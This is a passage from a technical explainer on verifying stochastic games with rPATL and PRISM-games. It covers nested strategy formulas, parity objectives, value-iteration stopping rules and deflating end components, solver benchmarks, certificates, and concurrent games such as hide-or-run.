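This equivalence is a theorem about the game, because "the robot can enforce it" and "the person can't prevent it" are different claims. The robot can enforce a result if it has one strategy that works against every opposing strategy. The person can't prevent the result if the robot has a suitable reply to each opposing strategy, even if the replies differ. In the earlier example of two doors, one of them locked, suppose nobody may toss a coin. For each way of locking the doors, some choice succeeds, but no single choice succeeds for both, so the opponent can't prevent success and the robot can't enforce it. In turn-based stochastic games, determinacy makes the two claims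 equivalent.

Each coalition operator also chooses its strategy afresh. With the waiting action, the following formula is true at s0:

⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ P≥1 [G ⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ P≥0.9 [F goal]]

The robot can satisfy this formula by waiting for ever at s0, since it could always still take the detour from there. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that the robot will reach the goal. The outer strategy can wait even though the inner one would reach the goal, because the formula doesn't require them to be the same strategy. Formulas joined by "and" can also rely on different strategies. The first three requirements in the table are all true at s0, but the first needs the detour and the third needs the corridor. Finding one strategy that meets several requirements is a separate problem.

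*Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems* (Parker, 2012), a talk on the same work, explains that the logic doesn't link the strategies because linking them would make it possible to express an undecidable problem about MDPs. Nesting still works well when the inner formula is about what a player can achieve, not about a strategy already in use. In Parker's example, a sensor must ensure, with probability above 0.99, that the system never enters a state from which a repairer can't restore it with probability at least 0.95.

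When the plan itself matters, the user can have PRISM-games compute a strategy for the first formula, build that strategy into the model, and then check the second formula. For instance, the expected time is six minutes with the detour built in. This checks only one strategy, so if the second formula fails, a different strategy might still satisfy both.

### Requirements on endless behaviour

rPATL allows only one temporal operator directly inside each P. That isn't enough for a patrol robot that must return to its charger again and again, which is written G F charger: at every moment, a visit still lies ahead. The extension rPATL* accepts any formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), in which operators such as G, F and U combine freely. One of Chen and colleagues' examples is (G safe) ∧ (F G success), for a system that visits only safe states and eventually stays in successful ones.

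To check such a formula, the solver first translates it into a deterministic parity automaton, a finite machine that reads the run step by step and assigns each step a number called a priority. The run satisfies the formula if the smallest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. For a robot that must visit both a charger and a depot infinitely often, the automaton's state records which place should come next. The automaton assigns priority 0 when the robot completes a round and priority 1 at all other steps. If the robot stops completing rounds, the only priority that occurs infinitely often is 1, which is odd, so the run fails the formula.

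The solver then combines the game with the machine, so that each new state pairs a game state with a machine state. The result is a stochastic parity game, in which lookup-table strategies are optimal. The controller therefore only needs to remember the machine's state, which takes one bit in Randour's example of the junction between two places. The combined game can be very large, because the worst-case number of machine states grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n.

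Parity objectives reduce to reachability. Once both players have fixed their lookup tables, the game is a Markov chain, and with probability 1 the run eventually stays in a set of states and visits each of them infinitely often. The controller wins if the smallest priority in that set is even, so the probability of winning is the probability of reaching a winning set. But these sets depend on what both players choose, so the solver can't mark them as targets beforehand. Older reductions used games with long-run average and discounted payoffs as intermediate steps.

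Berthon, Katoen and Zhou avoid these intermediate steps in *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (2025). They adapt a construction devised by Chatterjee and Fijalkow for parity games without chance. Each time play reaches a state, the new game ends there with a tiny probability, in a win if the state's priority is even and in a loss if it is odd. The controller's only aim is to reach the win. The probability of ending is much larger for small priorities than for large ones. Suppose it is 10⁻³ for priority 0 and 10⁻⁶ for priority 1. A run that would otherwise alternate between the two for ever then ends in a win with probability about 0.999, close to the certain win it has under the parity rule.

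A small enough error can't make a worse strategy look better. Berthon and colleagues prove that the values of any two pairs of strategies in the original game are either equal or differ by more than 1/((n!)² M^(2n²)), where n is the number of states and M is the largest denominator among the probabilities. If the error stays well below this gap, every optimal strategy in the reachability game is also optimal in the parity game, so the solver can hold one fixed and compute the true value.

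For five states and probabilities in tenths, the gap is about 7 × 10⁻⁵⁵, and the proof then requires an ending probability of at most about 10⁻⁶⁰ for priority 0. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps about sixteen digits, so it would round the chance of continuing to exactly 1 and the construction would have no effect. Exact fractions avoid this rounding, and the new game is only polynomially larger than the old one when its probabilities are written in binary. Any fast algorithm for reachability games would therefore solve parity games as well, but Berthon and colleagues doubt that the reduction will be efficient in practice.

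## How is a turn-based game solved, and when may the computation stop?

Checking most rPATL formulas comes down to one computation: for every state, the highest probability of reaching a target that the controller can guarantee. These values satisfy the same kind of equations as the corridor game:

V(s) = 1 if s is a target

V(s) = 0 if no path leads from s to a target

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′), if the controller chooses in s

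V(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′), if the environment chooses in s

Because of the max and the min, these aren't linear equations, and solvers usually approximate the solution in rounds.

### Value iteration from below

Value iteration assigns 1 to the targets and 0 to all other states, then applies the equations repeatedly. After k rounds, each state's number is the highest probability of reaching a target within k steps that the controller can guarantee. The numbers therefore never decrease, never exceed the values, and converge to them.

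The usual rule is to stop when a round changes the numbers by less than some threshold, such as 10⁻⁶, but the numbers may still be far from their final values. If each round leaves a share r of the error, the remaining error is r/(1 − r) times the last change. For a robot that always enters the corridor, r = 0.3, so the remaining error is 0.3/0.7 of the last change and the rule works well. For r = 0.999999, the remaining error is about a million times the last change.

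Suppose a process succeeds in each second with probability 10⁻⁷, fails with the same probability, and otherwise continues. It eventually succeeds in half of all runs. The first round of value iteration raises the estimate from 0 to 10⁻⁷. This change is smaller than the stopping threshold, so the solver stops and reports 10⁻⁷ instead of 0.5.

Eisentraut and colleagues ran the model checker PRISM on a 41-state model that other researchers had built to expose this weakness. PRISM reported 0.35, without a warning, when the true value was 0.9. In theory, a solver could run for a fixed number of iterations and then round its estimates to the exact fractions, but the number of iterations needed grows exponentially with the size of the game and is impractical even for small games.

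### Why iterating from above can get stuck

The solver can also compute an upper bound on the values. It starts a second sequence with 1 everywhere, except for 0 at states that can't reach the target, and applies the same equations. The values always lie between the two sequences, so once these are within ε of each other, the solver can stop with an error of at most ε. This method is called bounded value iteration or interval iteration. In some games, however, the upper sequence never converges to the values.

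Change the corridor game so that the person can send the robot back unharmed every time. At the junction a, the robot either takes a back route that succeeds with probability 0.5 or enters the corridor b. There the person either sends it back to a or lets it through, in which case it succeeds with probability 0.7. The equations are

a = max(b, 0.5)

b = min(a, 0.7)

| Round | Lower estimate of a | Lower estimate of b | Upper estimate of a | Upper estimate of b |
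|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The upper estimates stay at 0.7 forever, but the value is 0.5, because a person who always sends the robot back leaves it with only the back route. The equations allow 0.7 because a and b each get that value from the other, and a = b = x solves them for every x from 0.5 to 0.7. The correct solution is the smallest one, since a robot that goes back and forth forever never reaches the goal.

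The states a and b form an end component, a set of states in which play can stay forever if the players choose suitable actions. The original corridor game has no such set apart from its final states, because every blocked attempt may end the run. The upper estimates can still fall to the correct values when a game has an end component. If letting the robot through gave it only 0.4, the person would do so, and the estimates would fall to the correct 0.5 and 0.4. Eisentraut and colleagues prove that the upper estimates can fail to reach the correct values only when, in some end component, the environment's best exit is worse for the environment than the controller's best exit. Here the person's exit gives the robot 0.7 and the robot's own exit gives 0.5, so the person prefers to stay.

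In an MDP where the controller is the only player, the solver can remedy this by merging the states of each end component into one state that keeps only the exits. This works because the controller can reach every exit from anywhere inside the component, so all its states have the same value.

In a game, the states of an end component can have different values. Suppose a person in a hall sends the robot to door 1 or door 2. At either door, the robot can return to the hall or leave, and leaving succeeds with probability 0.5 at door 1 and 0.8 at door 2. The person always chooses door 1, so the hall and door 1 have value 0.5 and door 2 has value 0.8. Merging all three states would therefore be wrong, while merging the hall with door 1 is right only because 0.5 is less than 0.8. In a larger game, the solver is still estimating those two numbers, and if they are equal, it may never be able to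 tell from its estimates.

### Lowering the upper estimate to the best exit

Eisentraut and colleagues, who first presented their method at a conference in 2018, avoid merging. They leave the game as it is and correct the upper estimates during the iteration, which they call deflating. Each round has five steps:

1. Apply the equations once to the lower and the upper estimates.
2. In each environment state, keep only the actions that look best for the environment according to the lower estimates.
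3. Find the largest end components of the game that remains.
4. For each one, compute the controller's best exit, which is the highest upper estimate among the controller's actions that can leave the component. If there is no such action, the best exit is 0.
5. Lower the upper estimate of every state in the component to this number, unless it is already lower.

The solver stops when the two estimates for the starting state differ by less than ε.

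In the game with a and b, the first step gives a a lower estimate of 0.5 and an upper estimate of 1, and gives b estimates of 0 and 0.7. At b, sending the robot back leads to a lower estimate of 0.5 and letting it through leads to 0.7, so step 2 keeps only the action that sends it back. Step 3 finds the component {a, b}, whose best exit is the back route. Step 5 lowers both upper estimates to 0.5, so a's two bounds meet after one round. In the hall, step 2 keeps only the way to door 1, so the component is the hall and door 1, with a best exit of 0.5. In the next round, the upper estimate for door 2 falls to 0.8.

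The lower estimates may be poor at first, so the solver may examine the wrong components, but the upper bound is still valid. At each state it controls in an end component, the environment has an action that keeps play inside, so it can wait for the controller to leave. If the controller never leaves, play never reaches the target. No state in the component can therefore be worth more than the controller's best exit.

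The proof that the bounds eventually meet starts from the states where the remaining gap between them is largest. An action that can lead out of this set averages in a smaller gap, so it can't produce the largest one. The actions that sustain the gap must therefore stay inside the set, so the set contains an end component. Once the lower estimates are close enough to the values, step 3 finds a component there and step 5 lowers its upper estimate, so the gap can't persist. The journal version corrects the 2018 proof, which didn't account for the fact that the components found in step 3 can change from round to round. They eventually stop changing, which is enough for the proof to work.

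When two exits have the same value, the solver may keep finding only part of a component. This is harmless because the remaining states then take their upper estimates from their own exits.

The final estimates must also yield strategies, and as the waiting robot showed, an action can look optimal without making progress. Eisentraut and colleagues give what they believe is the first explicit procedure for doing this in games. The environment plays the best action according to the upper estimates. From the actions that are best according to the lower estimates, the controller plays one that also brings it closer to the target, which it finds by searching backward from the targets.

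### What the guarantee costs

On most of the games that Eisentraut and colleagues tried, the guarantee added a few seconds. On an energy-management model with 62,245 states, PRISM-games took 10 seconds without error bounds, and their method took 14. The exception was a cloud-computing model with 34,954 states, half of them in separate components that needed deflating. PRISM-games took 9 seconds on that model, and their method took 123 even when it carried out steps 2 to 5 only in every tenth round. When it carried them out in every round, it didn't finish within 15 minutes.

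Another version of the solver simulates runs and updates only the states it visits. Each player takes the action that looks most promising according to the current bounds, so the solver soon stops visiting parts of the game that can't affect the answer. On the cloud model, it visited only 768 states and took 12 seconds. On a team-formation model with 96,666 states, it ran out of time, while the full method took 14 seconds.

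In *Comparison of algorithms for simple stochastic games* (2022), Křetínský, Ramneantu and colleagues reimplemented the full method and solved the same cloud model in 2 seconds. The simulation-based version was faster only on that model, and on many others it was much slower or didn't finish. It ran in an older version of PRISM-games, which may explain part of the difference. The guarantee usually added negligible overhead. Plain value iteration without bounds gave wrong answers on three of their models, each off by more than 0.1.

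### Other ways to bound the error

Optimistic value iteration guesses an upper bound by iterating from below until the estimates hardly move, then adding a small margin. It applies the equations once to this guess, and if no state's number rises, the guess is a valid upper bound. For the robot that always enters the corridor, the equation is v = 0.6 + 0.3v. A guess of 0.86 gives 0.858, which is lower, so 0.86 is an upper bound. A guess of 0.856, which is below the true value of about 0.8571, gives 0.8568, which is higher, so the solver rejects it and continues from below. Iteration from below usually gets close to the value quickly, so a good guess often takes little more computation than the plain method.

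Sound value iteration addresses slow convergence. For each state, it records the probability of reaching the target within k steps and the probability of still being undecided after k steps. After one trip into the corridor, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3. If the undecided runs always start again from an equally good position, the total probability of reaching the target is 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3² × 0.6 + …, which equals 0.6/(1 − 0.3), or 6/7. The method computes this ratio for every state and uses the smallest and largest ratios as bounds on the probability that an undecided run eventually reaches the target. Here all the ratios are equal, so the bounds coincide and the method stops after one trip.

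*Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Azeem, Kretinsky and Weininger, 2025) gives an example in which a process succeeds with probability 0.01 at each step and continues with probability 0.98. Bounded value iteration needs 682 rounds to reach a precision of 10⁻⁶, while sound value iteration needs one.

The method was designed for MDPs without end components and needed two changes to work for games in general. First, the ratio is based on the players repeating the same choices forever, but a different estimate for the undecided runs might make another action better, so the solver caps its bounds at the point where a player would switch. Second, in an end component the probability of being undecided can stay at 1, which makes the ratio 0/0. Deflating is hard to add because the method keeps no separate upper estimate for each state.

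Azeem and colleagues found that even forcing the controller to take its best exit can fail. In their example, the controller has two states, both worth 1/2. The first exit succeeds with probability 1/3 and leads back with probability 1/3. The second succeeds with probability 0.4 and leads back with probability 0.2. The first exit's estimate starts higher (2/3 against 0.6) but drops to 5/9 after another round, so the solver switches to the second exit and discards what it had computed for the first. It then alternates between the two exits forever. The repaired version leaves a state's numbers unchanged for a round whenever an update would worsen its upper bound, and it splits components into smaller pieces, each with its own exit. Azeem and colleagues offer this as a complement to bounded value iteration, which handles end components well but is slow when a process is likely to repeat many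 times.

A third approach, from *Widest Path Games and Maximality Inheritance in Bounded Value Iteration* (Phalakarn, Tsai and Hasuo, 2025), gives each action a width, the average of the upper estimates of its possible next states. A path to the target is as wide as its narrowest action, and a path that never reaches the target has width 0. In each round, the algorithm solves a game without chance in which the controller looks for a wide path and chooses which possible next state follows each action, while the environment tries to keep the path narrow. The resulting widths become the new upper estimates, and the algorithm never has to look for end components.

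In the game with a and b, the initial widths are 1 for entering the corridor, 1 for sending the robot back, 0.7 for letting it through and 0.5 for the back route. The person sends the robot back, so every path to the goal must use the back route and has width 0.5. Both upper estimates therefore fall to 0.5 in the first round. Cycles can't keep an estimate high, because only paths that reach the goal count.

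The solver finds the widths with a variant of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm that considers each action at most once per round. An earlier version of the method used the lower estimates to fix the environment's actions first, and its proof was more complicated. The new version computes the upper estimates independently of the lower ones. Phalakarn and colleagues report that it does particularly well on games with many end components, where deflating takes a lot of computation.

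### Stopping rules for other objectives

For expected rewards, the upper estimates can't start at 1, so the solver must first compute a number that is certain to be large enough. The lower estimates can also get stuck. For the robot that may wait with zero reward, iteration from 0 stays at 0 even when waiting forever counts as infinite time. For such cases, Křetínský and colleagues suggest a counterpart to deflating that would raise the lower estimates of a component.

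For the parity objectives that rPATL* needs, *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) gives an algorithm that computes lower and upper bounds on the value, always terminates, and reaches any chosen precision. Its proof also examines the states where the gap between the bounds is largest. The algorithm avoids the extremely small probabilities that reducing parity games to reachability introduces.

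### Strategy iteration and quadratic programming

Strategy iteration improves a strategy instead of a set of numbers. The solver fixes a strategy for the controller, computes the environment's best reply by solving an MDP, and then switches the controller to a better action wherever one exists. It repeats the last two steps until the controller's strategy stops changing.

Suppose the robot's initial strategy in the original corridor game is to take the corridor. The person's best reply is to block, which gives 6/7 at both s0 and s1. The detour gives 0.9, so the robot switches to it. With this new strategy fixed, s0 is worth 0.9 and s1 is worth min(0.95, 0.87) = 0.87. No further switch improves these values, so the strategy is optimal.

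The method ends with an exact answer because there are finitely many lookup tables and each round improves the current one. Each round solves the opponent's problem completely, which prevents the cycling that can occur when both sides improve at once. The controller switches only when the new action is strictly better, because otherwise it could alternate forever between equally good ones. The first strategy must ensure that play ends, and a backward search from the final states can construct such a strategy.

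Quadratic programming states the whole game as one optimization problem. For the corridor game, with v0 and v1 as the values of s0 and s1, the problem is to minimize

(v0 − 0.9)(v0 − v1) + (v1 − 0.95)(v1 − 0.6 − 0.3v0)

subject to v0 ≥ 0.9, v0 ≥ v1, v1 ≤ 0.95 and v1 ≤ 0.6 + 0.3v0. The constraints make both factors of the first product non-negative and both factors of the second non-positive, so the sum can't be below 0. It is 0 only if each state's value equals the value of one of its actions. The solution is v0 = 0.9 and v1 = 0.87.

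End components are a problem here too, because they allow more than one solution. For the game with a and b, every a = b = x between 0.5 and 0.7 meets the constraints and makes the sum 0. Condon's original version removes the components by adding a tiny chance of losing to every action. Křetínský and colleagues instead add constraints that tie each component to its exits. These constraints must cover every combination of the two players' strategies inside the component, so their number grows exponentially with its size. This is practical for components of three states, but their solvers failed on a single component of 201.

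### How the methods compare

Křetínský and colleagues implemented all three approaches in PRISM-games and ran them on 34 test cases with up to 480,464 states. They used the realistic models they knew of and added some extreme cases of their own. Each run had a 15-minute limit, and the value-iteration methods used a precision of 10⁻⁶. The table gives times in seconds for eight of the tests. Its value-iteration times are for a version that deflates only every hundredth round.

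| Model | States | Bounded value iteration | Strategy iteration | Quadratic programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | 34,954 | 2 | under 1 | over 900 |
| Two investors | 172,240 | 13 | 38 | over 900 |
| Robot, 10 × 10 grid | 400,000 | 10 | 11 | 98 |
| Robot, 15 × 15 grid, first property | 480,464 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Robot, 15 × 15 grid, second property | 480,464 | over 900 | 797 | over 900 |
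| Chain of 1,000 small end components | 3,002 | 151 | 56 | 4 |
| One large end component | 20,003 | 226 | over 900 | over 900 |
| Model built to slow value iteration | 61 | over 900 | over 900 | under 1 |

The number of states is a poor predictor of how hard a game is to solve. All three methods solved the first property on the 15 × 15 grid within seconds, but two of them failed on a model with 61 states. The two properties on the large grid have the same number of states, but the first has no end components to deal with and the second has six.

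Bounded value iteration and strategy iteration took similar times on most of the realistic models, so neither is the obvious default. Plain value iteration needed 729 seconds for the second property on the large grid, and the extra work of computing an upper bound pushed the bounded version past the time limit. Running time also depends on how often the algorithm deflates. Deflating in every round cut the time from 151 seconds to 36 on the chain of 1,000 components, but raised it from 226 seconds to 856 on the large component.

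Quadratic programming was erratic, and its results depended heavily on the commercial solver used. It solved 19 of the tests with Gurobi but only 7 with CPLEX. A variant that allows higher-order terms solved 26. The variant used about as much memory as the other two methods, while quadratic programming used up to 9.5 gigabytes on the largest models.

Strategy iteration failed on the 61-state model because of how PRISM-games implemented it. After fixing both strategies, PRISM-games computed the values of the remaining Markov chain by ordinary value iteration, so it had the same weakness as that method. A linear-equation solver could have done this step exactly.

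### Rounding errors

The proofs for all these methods assume exact arithmetic, but most solvers use floating-point numbers. Condon's tiny chance of losing has to be smaller than (1/4)ⁿ for a game with n states. At 27 states, that limit is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is lost to rounding when the computer subtracts it from 1. The original quadratic program returned wrong results on some tests for this reason.

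Errors can also build up from one part of a game to the next. Many games can be divided into parts that play never re-enters after leaving, and a solver can save time by solving the last part first and working backwards. If it solves each part only to within ε, the next part starts from slightly inexact values. This shortcut made bounded value iteration fail on the chains of small components. By the fifteenth component, the changes in each round were too small for the computer to represent, so the estimates stopped improving.

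The 61-state model belongs to a family in which the probability of reaching the target from the start without first returning to the start shrinks as the model grows. Quadratic programming solved this model correctly but returned a wrong answer when Křetínský and colleagues lengthened the model's chains by one state. The variant with higher-order terms was already wrong at 61 states when it solved the model part by part. For such models, Křetínský and colleagues advise using a solver with arbitrary-precision arithmetic.

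Bounded value iteration can be protected against rounding errors with less computation. If the computer rounds every lower estimate down and every upper estimate up, both bounds remain valid. They may then stop moving before they meet, leaving the user with a wide interval that still contains the true value.

### Checking a result afterwards

A user who doesn't trust the solver can ask for a certificate, which is extra output that makes the answer easy to check. For an upper bound, the numbers computed for the states are enough. They must be 1 at the targets. At each controller state, the number must be at least as high as the average under every action, and at each environment state, at least as high as the average under some action. Optimistic value iteration applies this test to its guesses. Numbers that pass are upper bounds because value iteration from below starts beneath them, and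 no round can raise its values above them.

In the corridor game, the values 0.9 for s0 and 0.87 for s1 pass the test. At s0, 0.9 is at least as large as both 0.9 and 0.87, and at s1, blocking gives 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.87. Rounding could make these equalities fail by a tiny amount. Slightly higher values, such as 0.9001 and 0.8701, leave enough room for rounding error, and a checker can confirm them with exact fractions.

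A lower bound needs more than the reverse test, which checks one chosen action at each controller state and every action at each environment state. In the game with a and b, the false value of 0.7 for both states passes this test if the robot always enters the corridor. The certificate therefore also gives a rank to each state whose number is above 0, with rank 0 for the targets. The controller's chosen action and every environment action must have some chance of leading to a state of lower rank. Play then can't cycle forever among these states, and the numbers are true lower bounds.

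No ranking exists for the false value 0.7, because a and b would each need a lower rank than the other. For 0.5, the robot takes the back route, which may lead straight to the goal, so a gets rank 1. From b, the person either sends the robot to a or lets it through with some chance of reaching the goal, so b gets rank 2.

Checking both certificates takes one pass over the game's transitions, regardless of how long the solver ran or what arithmetic it used. The lower certificate also lists actions that form a strategy guaranteeing the controller at least the stated probability.

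## What changes when the controller and the environment move at the same time?

The solution methods described so far assume that the players take turns, so whoever moves second has seen the other's move. But when a robot and a person meet in a corridor, each steps to one side before knowing what the other will do. Such encounters can be modeled as a concurrent game, in which both players choose an action at the same time in each state, and the pair of actions determines the probability of each next state. Turn-based games are the special case in which at most one player has more than one action available in each state.

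Suppose that the robot and the person are walking towards each other, and each picks the north or the south wall. On different sides they always get past each other. On the same side they pass with probability 0.5 and otherwise collide. The robot's chance of success is then

| | Person takes north | Person takes south |
|---|---|---|
| Robot takes north | 0.5 | 1 |
| Robot takes south | 1 | 0.5 |

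If the person sees the robot's move first, the worst they can do is copy it, so the value is 0.5. If the robot sees the person's move first, it takes the other side and the value is 1. If they move at the same time, a robot that tosses a fair coin passes with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, whichever side the person takes. The robot can't guarantee more, because if the person also tosses a fair coin, every robot strategy passes with probability 0.75. Without the coin, the robot can guarantee only 0.5.

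### A matrix game in every state

A table like this one, with a row for each controller action and a column for each environment action, is a matrix game. Linear programming solves it. Let p be the probability that the robot takes the north side. The program maximizes v subject to 0 ≤ p ≤ 1 and one constraint for each thing the person can do:

v ≤ 0.5p + 1 × (1 − p)

v ≤ 1 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p)

The solution is p = 0.5 and v = 0.75. The best probabilities aren't always equal. If the south side is wider, so that the two pass with probability 0.7 when both choose it, the robot should take the north side with probability 0.375. This guarantees a passing probability of 0.8125, whereas a fair coin guarantees 0.75.

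In a game with many states, each entry of the matrix is an average over the values of the next states:

V(s) = value of the matrix game with entries Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) × V(s′)

Value iteration still works, but the solver now computes the value of a matrix game instead of taking a maximum or a minimum. Suppose that two walkers on the same side pass with probability 0.5, collide with probability 0.2, and otherwise step back and try again. The robot still tosses a fair coin, so v = 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.3v) + 0.5, which gives about 0.882. The first three rounds of iteration from below give 0.75, 0.8625 and 0.879.

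### Choosing between a turn-based and a concurrent model

A modeller who doesn't know how much the environment sees can assume that it sees the controller's move before choosing its own. This gives a safe bound, because a person who sees the move can still do anything they could have done without seeing it. The bound may be pessimistic, as 0.5 is here. Letting the robot see the person's step instead gives 1, which is a valid guarantee only if the robot can observe that step and react in time.

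De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (*Concurrent Reachability Games*, 1998) call the turn-based model naive because the two sides choose independently in realistic systems. The turn-based model is still worth trying first. If the robot has to pass with probability 0.5, always taking the north side is enough, and the engineer needs neither randomness nor a concurrent solver. For a requirement of 0.7, the engineer needs the concurrent model, which takes more computation to solve. Parker says the main bottleneck is solving a matrix game at every state in every round.

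### Can a robot keep its coin toss secret?

The guarantee of 0.75 holds even if the person knows the robot's strategy, including the probabilities, but it fails if the person learns the result of a toss before choosing a side. De Alfaro and colleagues explain that randomness helps because an opponent can work out every move of a deterministic strategy in advance, while a randomised strategy postpones the choice until the moment of play.

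A deployed robot can reveal its choice before it moves. Its wheels may turn before it changes course, or its software may restart the same pseudo-random sequence every morning, so anyone who has recorded one day's choices can predict the next day's. If the person detects the robot's choice in time with probability d and copies it, the coin-tossing robot passes with probability 0.75 − 0.25d, which is 0.65 for d = 0.4. An engineer who can't put an upper limit on d should rely only on the turn-based value of 0.5.

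Hiding the choice is also a disadvantage when the person is cooperative. Someone who sees early that the robot is heading for the north side can take the south side, and the two are then certain to pass each other. Whether a robot should be unpredictable therefore depends on whether the engineer expects people to obstruct it or help it.

### Values that no strategy attains

The robot in the passing game has a best strategy, but in some concurrent games strategies can approach the value without reaching it. The standard example is hide-or-run, which de Alfaro and colleagues adapted from Kumar and Shiau (1981). A player hiding behind a hill wants to get home, and the opponent has one snowball. In each round the player hides or runs while the opponent waits or throws. A player who runs gets home if the opponent waits and loses if the opponent throws. If the opponent throws while the player is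 hiding, the snowball is gone and the player gets home. If the player hides and the opponent waits, they play another round.

Suppose the player runs with probability p in each round. An opponent who throws in the first round hits with probability p. A later throw is less likely to hit, because the player may already be home. If the opponent never throws, the player eventually gets home. The strategy therefore succeeds with probability at least 1 − p. The player can bring this probability arbitrarily close to 1 by making p small, so the value of the game is 1.

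No strategy guarantees a win with probability exactly 1. A player who never runs stays behind the hill for as long as the opponent waits. Under any other strategy, there is a first round in which the player runs with positive probability, and the opponent can throw in that round.

De Alfaro and colleagues call this limit-sure winning, as opposed to almost-sure winning, in which a single strategy succeeds with probability 1. The difference matters for a robot with limited battery life, because in limit-sure games no bound on the expected time holds for all the near-optimal strategies. Against an opponent who always waits, a player with p = 0.01 needs 100 rounds on average, and one with p = 0.0001 needs 10,000.

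Only the player trying to reach a target may lack an optimal strategy. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) notes that the opposing player has an optimal strategy that depends only on the current state. A controller that only has to stay safe therefore always has an optimal strategy, though it may have to be random. A controller with a target may have only near-optimal strategies, and these can require probabilities so small that writing them out takes exponential space. *Optimal strategies in concurrent reachability games* (Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux, 2021) gives a procedure for finding the states from which an optimal strategy exists. It also characterizes the matrix games that guarantee one, so a modeller can ensure that an optimal strategy exists by building a game only from these.

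### Checking rPATL formulas in concurrent games

*Automated Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2018) presented the first implemented method for checking rPATL on concurrent games, as an extension of PRISM-games. The formulas mean the same as before, and the algorithm still merges the coalition into one player and everyone else into the other. A formula with a step bound k still takes k rounds. The linear programs also supply the strategy, which is now a probability distribution over actions in each state. For step-bounded formulas, the controller needs a separate distribution for each number of remaining steps.

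When no strategy attains the value of a game, the algorithm's answer can differ from the formula's definition at a threshold equal to that value. In hide-or-run, the formula ⟨⟨player⟩⟩ P≥1 [F home] is false by definition, because no strategy gets the player home with probability 1. But the algorithm reports it as true, because it compares the threshold with the value, which is 1. At a threshold of 0.99 the algorithm and the definition agree, because the player can meet the threshold by running with probability 0.01. A user who needs a strategy as well as an answer should therefore set the threshold slightly below the value.

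For formulas without a step bound, the solver needs a stopping rule. Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2020) stop when successive estimates are close and acknowledge that this gives no error bound. In hide-or-run, the estimate after k rounds is k/(k + 1). With a stopping threshold of 10⁻⁶, the solver stops after about a thousand rounds with an error of about 0.001, a thousand times the threshold. A preliminary graph search can avoid this error by finding all the states with value 1, but this doesn't help when the value lies between 0 and 1.

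### Why the turn-based stopping rule fails

*Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) illustrates the problem with a slippery version of hide-or-run, in which a player who runs while the opponent waits gets home, stays in place, or falls and loses, each with probability 1/3.

The value of the game is 0.5. The opponent can keep the player from doing better than 0.5 by always waiting, because a runner is as likely to fall as to get home. The player can guarantee 0.5 by running with probability 0.5 in each round, because a throw then misses half the time, and if the opponent waits, the player still has an even chance.

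The upper estimate U starts at 1. The matrix game for the next round is

| | Opponent throws | Opponent waits |
|---|---|---|
| Player runs | 0 | (1 + U)/3 |
| Player hides | 1 | U |

Hiding gives at least U against both actions, so the upper estimate stays at 1 forever. Every number from 0.5 to 1 solves the equation, as several numbers did in the turn-based game with end components.

In turn-based games, the remedy was to lower the upper estimate to that of the controller's best exit. Here, running is the only action that leaves the hiding place whatever the opponent does, and its worst case is 0 because of the snowball. Lowering the estimate to 0 would be wrong, since the value is 0.5. A mixed strategy that almost always hides and runs with a tiny probability also leaves eventually, but its estimate can be arbitrarily close to 1, so using it as the exit wouldn't lower the upper estimate.

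Two earlier proposals had errors on this point. The algorithm in *Termination Criteria for Solving Concurrent Safety and Reachability Games* sometimes returned upper bounds below the true value. *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (Eisentraut, Křetínský and Rotar, 2019) defined exits by single actions, and Grobelna and colleagues show that its bounds need not converge in games with end components.

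The method that works removes parts of the matrix before computing the exit. It looks for end components where, at every state, the controller's best strategy under the upper estimates is one the opponent can trap, and every strategy certain to leave is worse. In the example, the strategy that can be trapped is hiding. The method then keeps only the opponent's best replies that trap this strategy (waiting) and the controller's other actions that can leave against those replies (running). This leaves the single entry (1 + U)/3, and the solver lowers the upper estimate to that value.

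The new number is a valid upper bound. If the player hides almost all the time, throwing is a bad choice for the opponent, so the opponent waits. When the player occasionally runs, play leaves through the entry where the player runs and the opponent waits, and no other way out is worth more.

| Round | Lower estimate | Upper estimate, uncorrected | Upper estimate, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
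| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.357 | 1 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 0.413 | 1 | 0.519 |
| 8 | 0.490 | 1 | 0.5001 |

In a component with several states, the solver computes this number for each state and lowers every state's estimate to the highest of them. Some states may be unable to reach that best exit, so the solver sets aside the states that have it and repeats the procedure on the rest. In one example with three states, this lowers all three estimates to 0.9, then two of them to 0.7, then one to 0.2, in a single round.

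Grobelna and colleagues prove that the two bounds always enclose the value and eventually come within any chosen distance of each other. They leave an efficient implementation to future work. The number of rounds is doubly exponential in the number of states in the worst case, but a stopping rule lets the solver finish early on easier games.

A user without such a solver can still get a sound guarantee for a particular controller. Fixing the controller's probabilities turns the model into an MDP, which sound methods can solve. The worst case in that MDP is a lower bound on the value of the game. Fixing the environment's strategy instead gives an upper bound, but the bound is useless if the strategy is poorly chosen. In the slippery game, for example, an opponent who throws with even a tiny probability in every round lets a patient player get home for certain, so the upper bound is 1.

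### When the environment has goals of its own

So far the environment player has wanted the controller to fail, but the person in the corridor usually wants to get past as well. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2018), in *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games*, extended rPATL to players with different goals that aren't directly opposed. The formula

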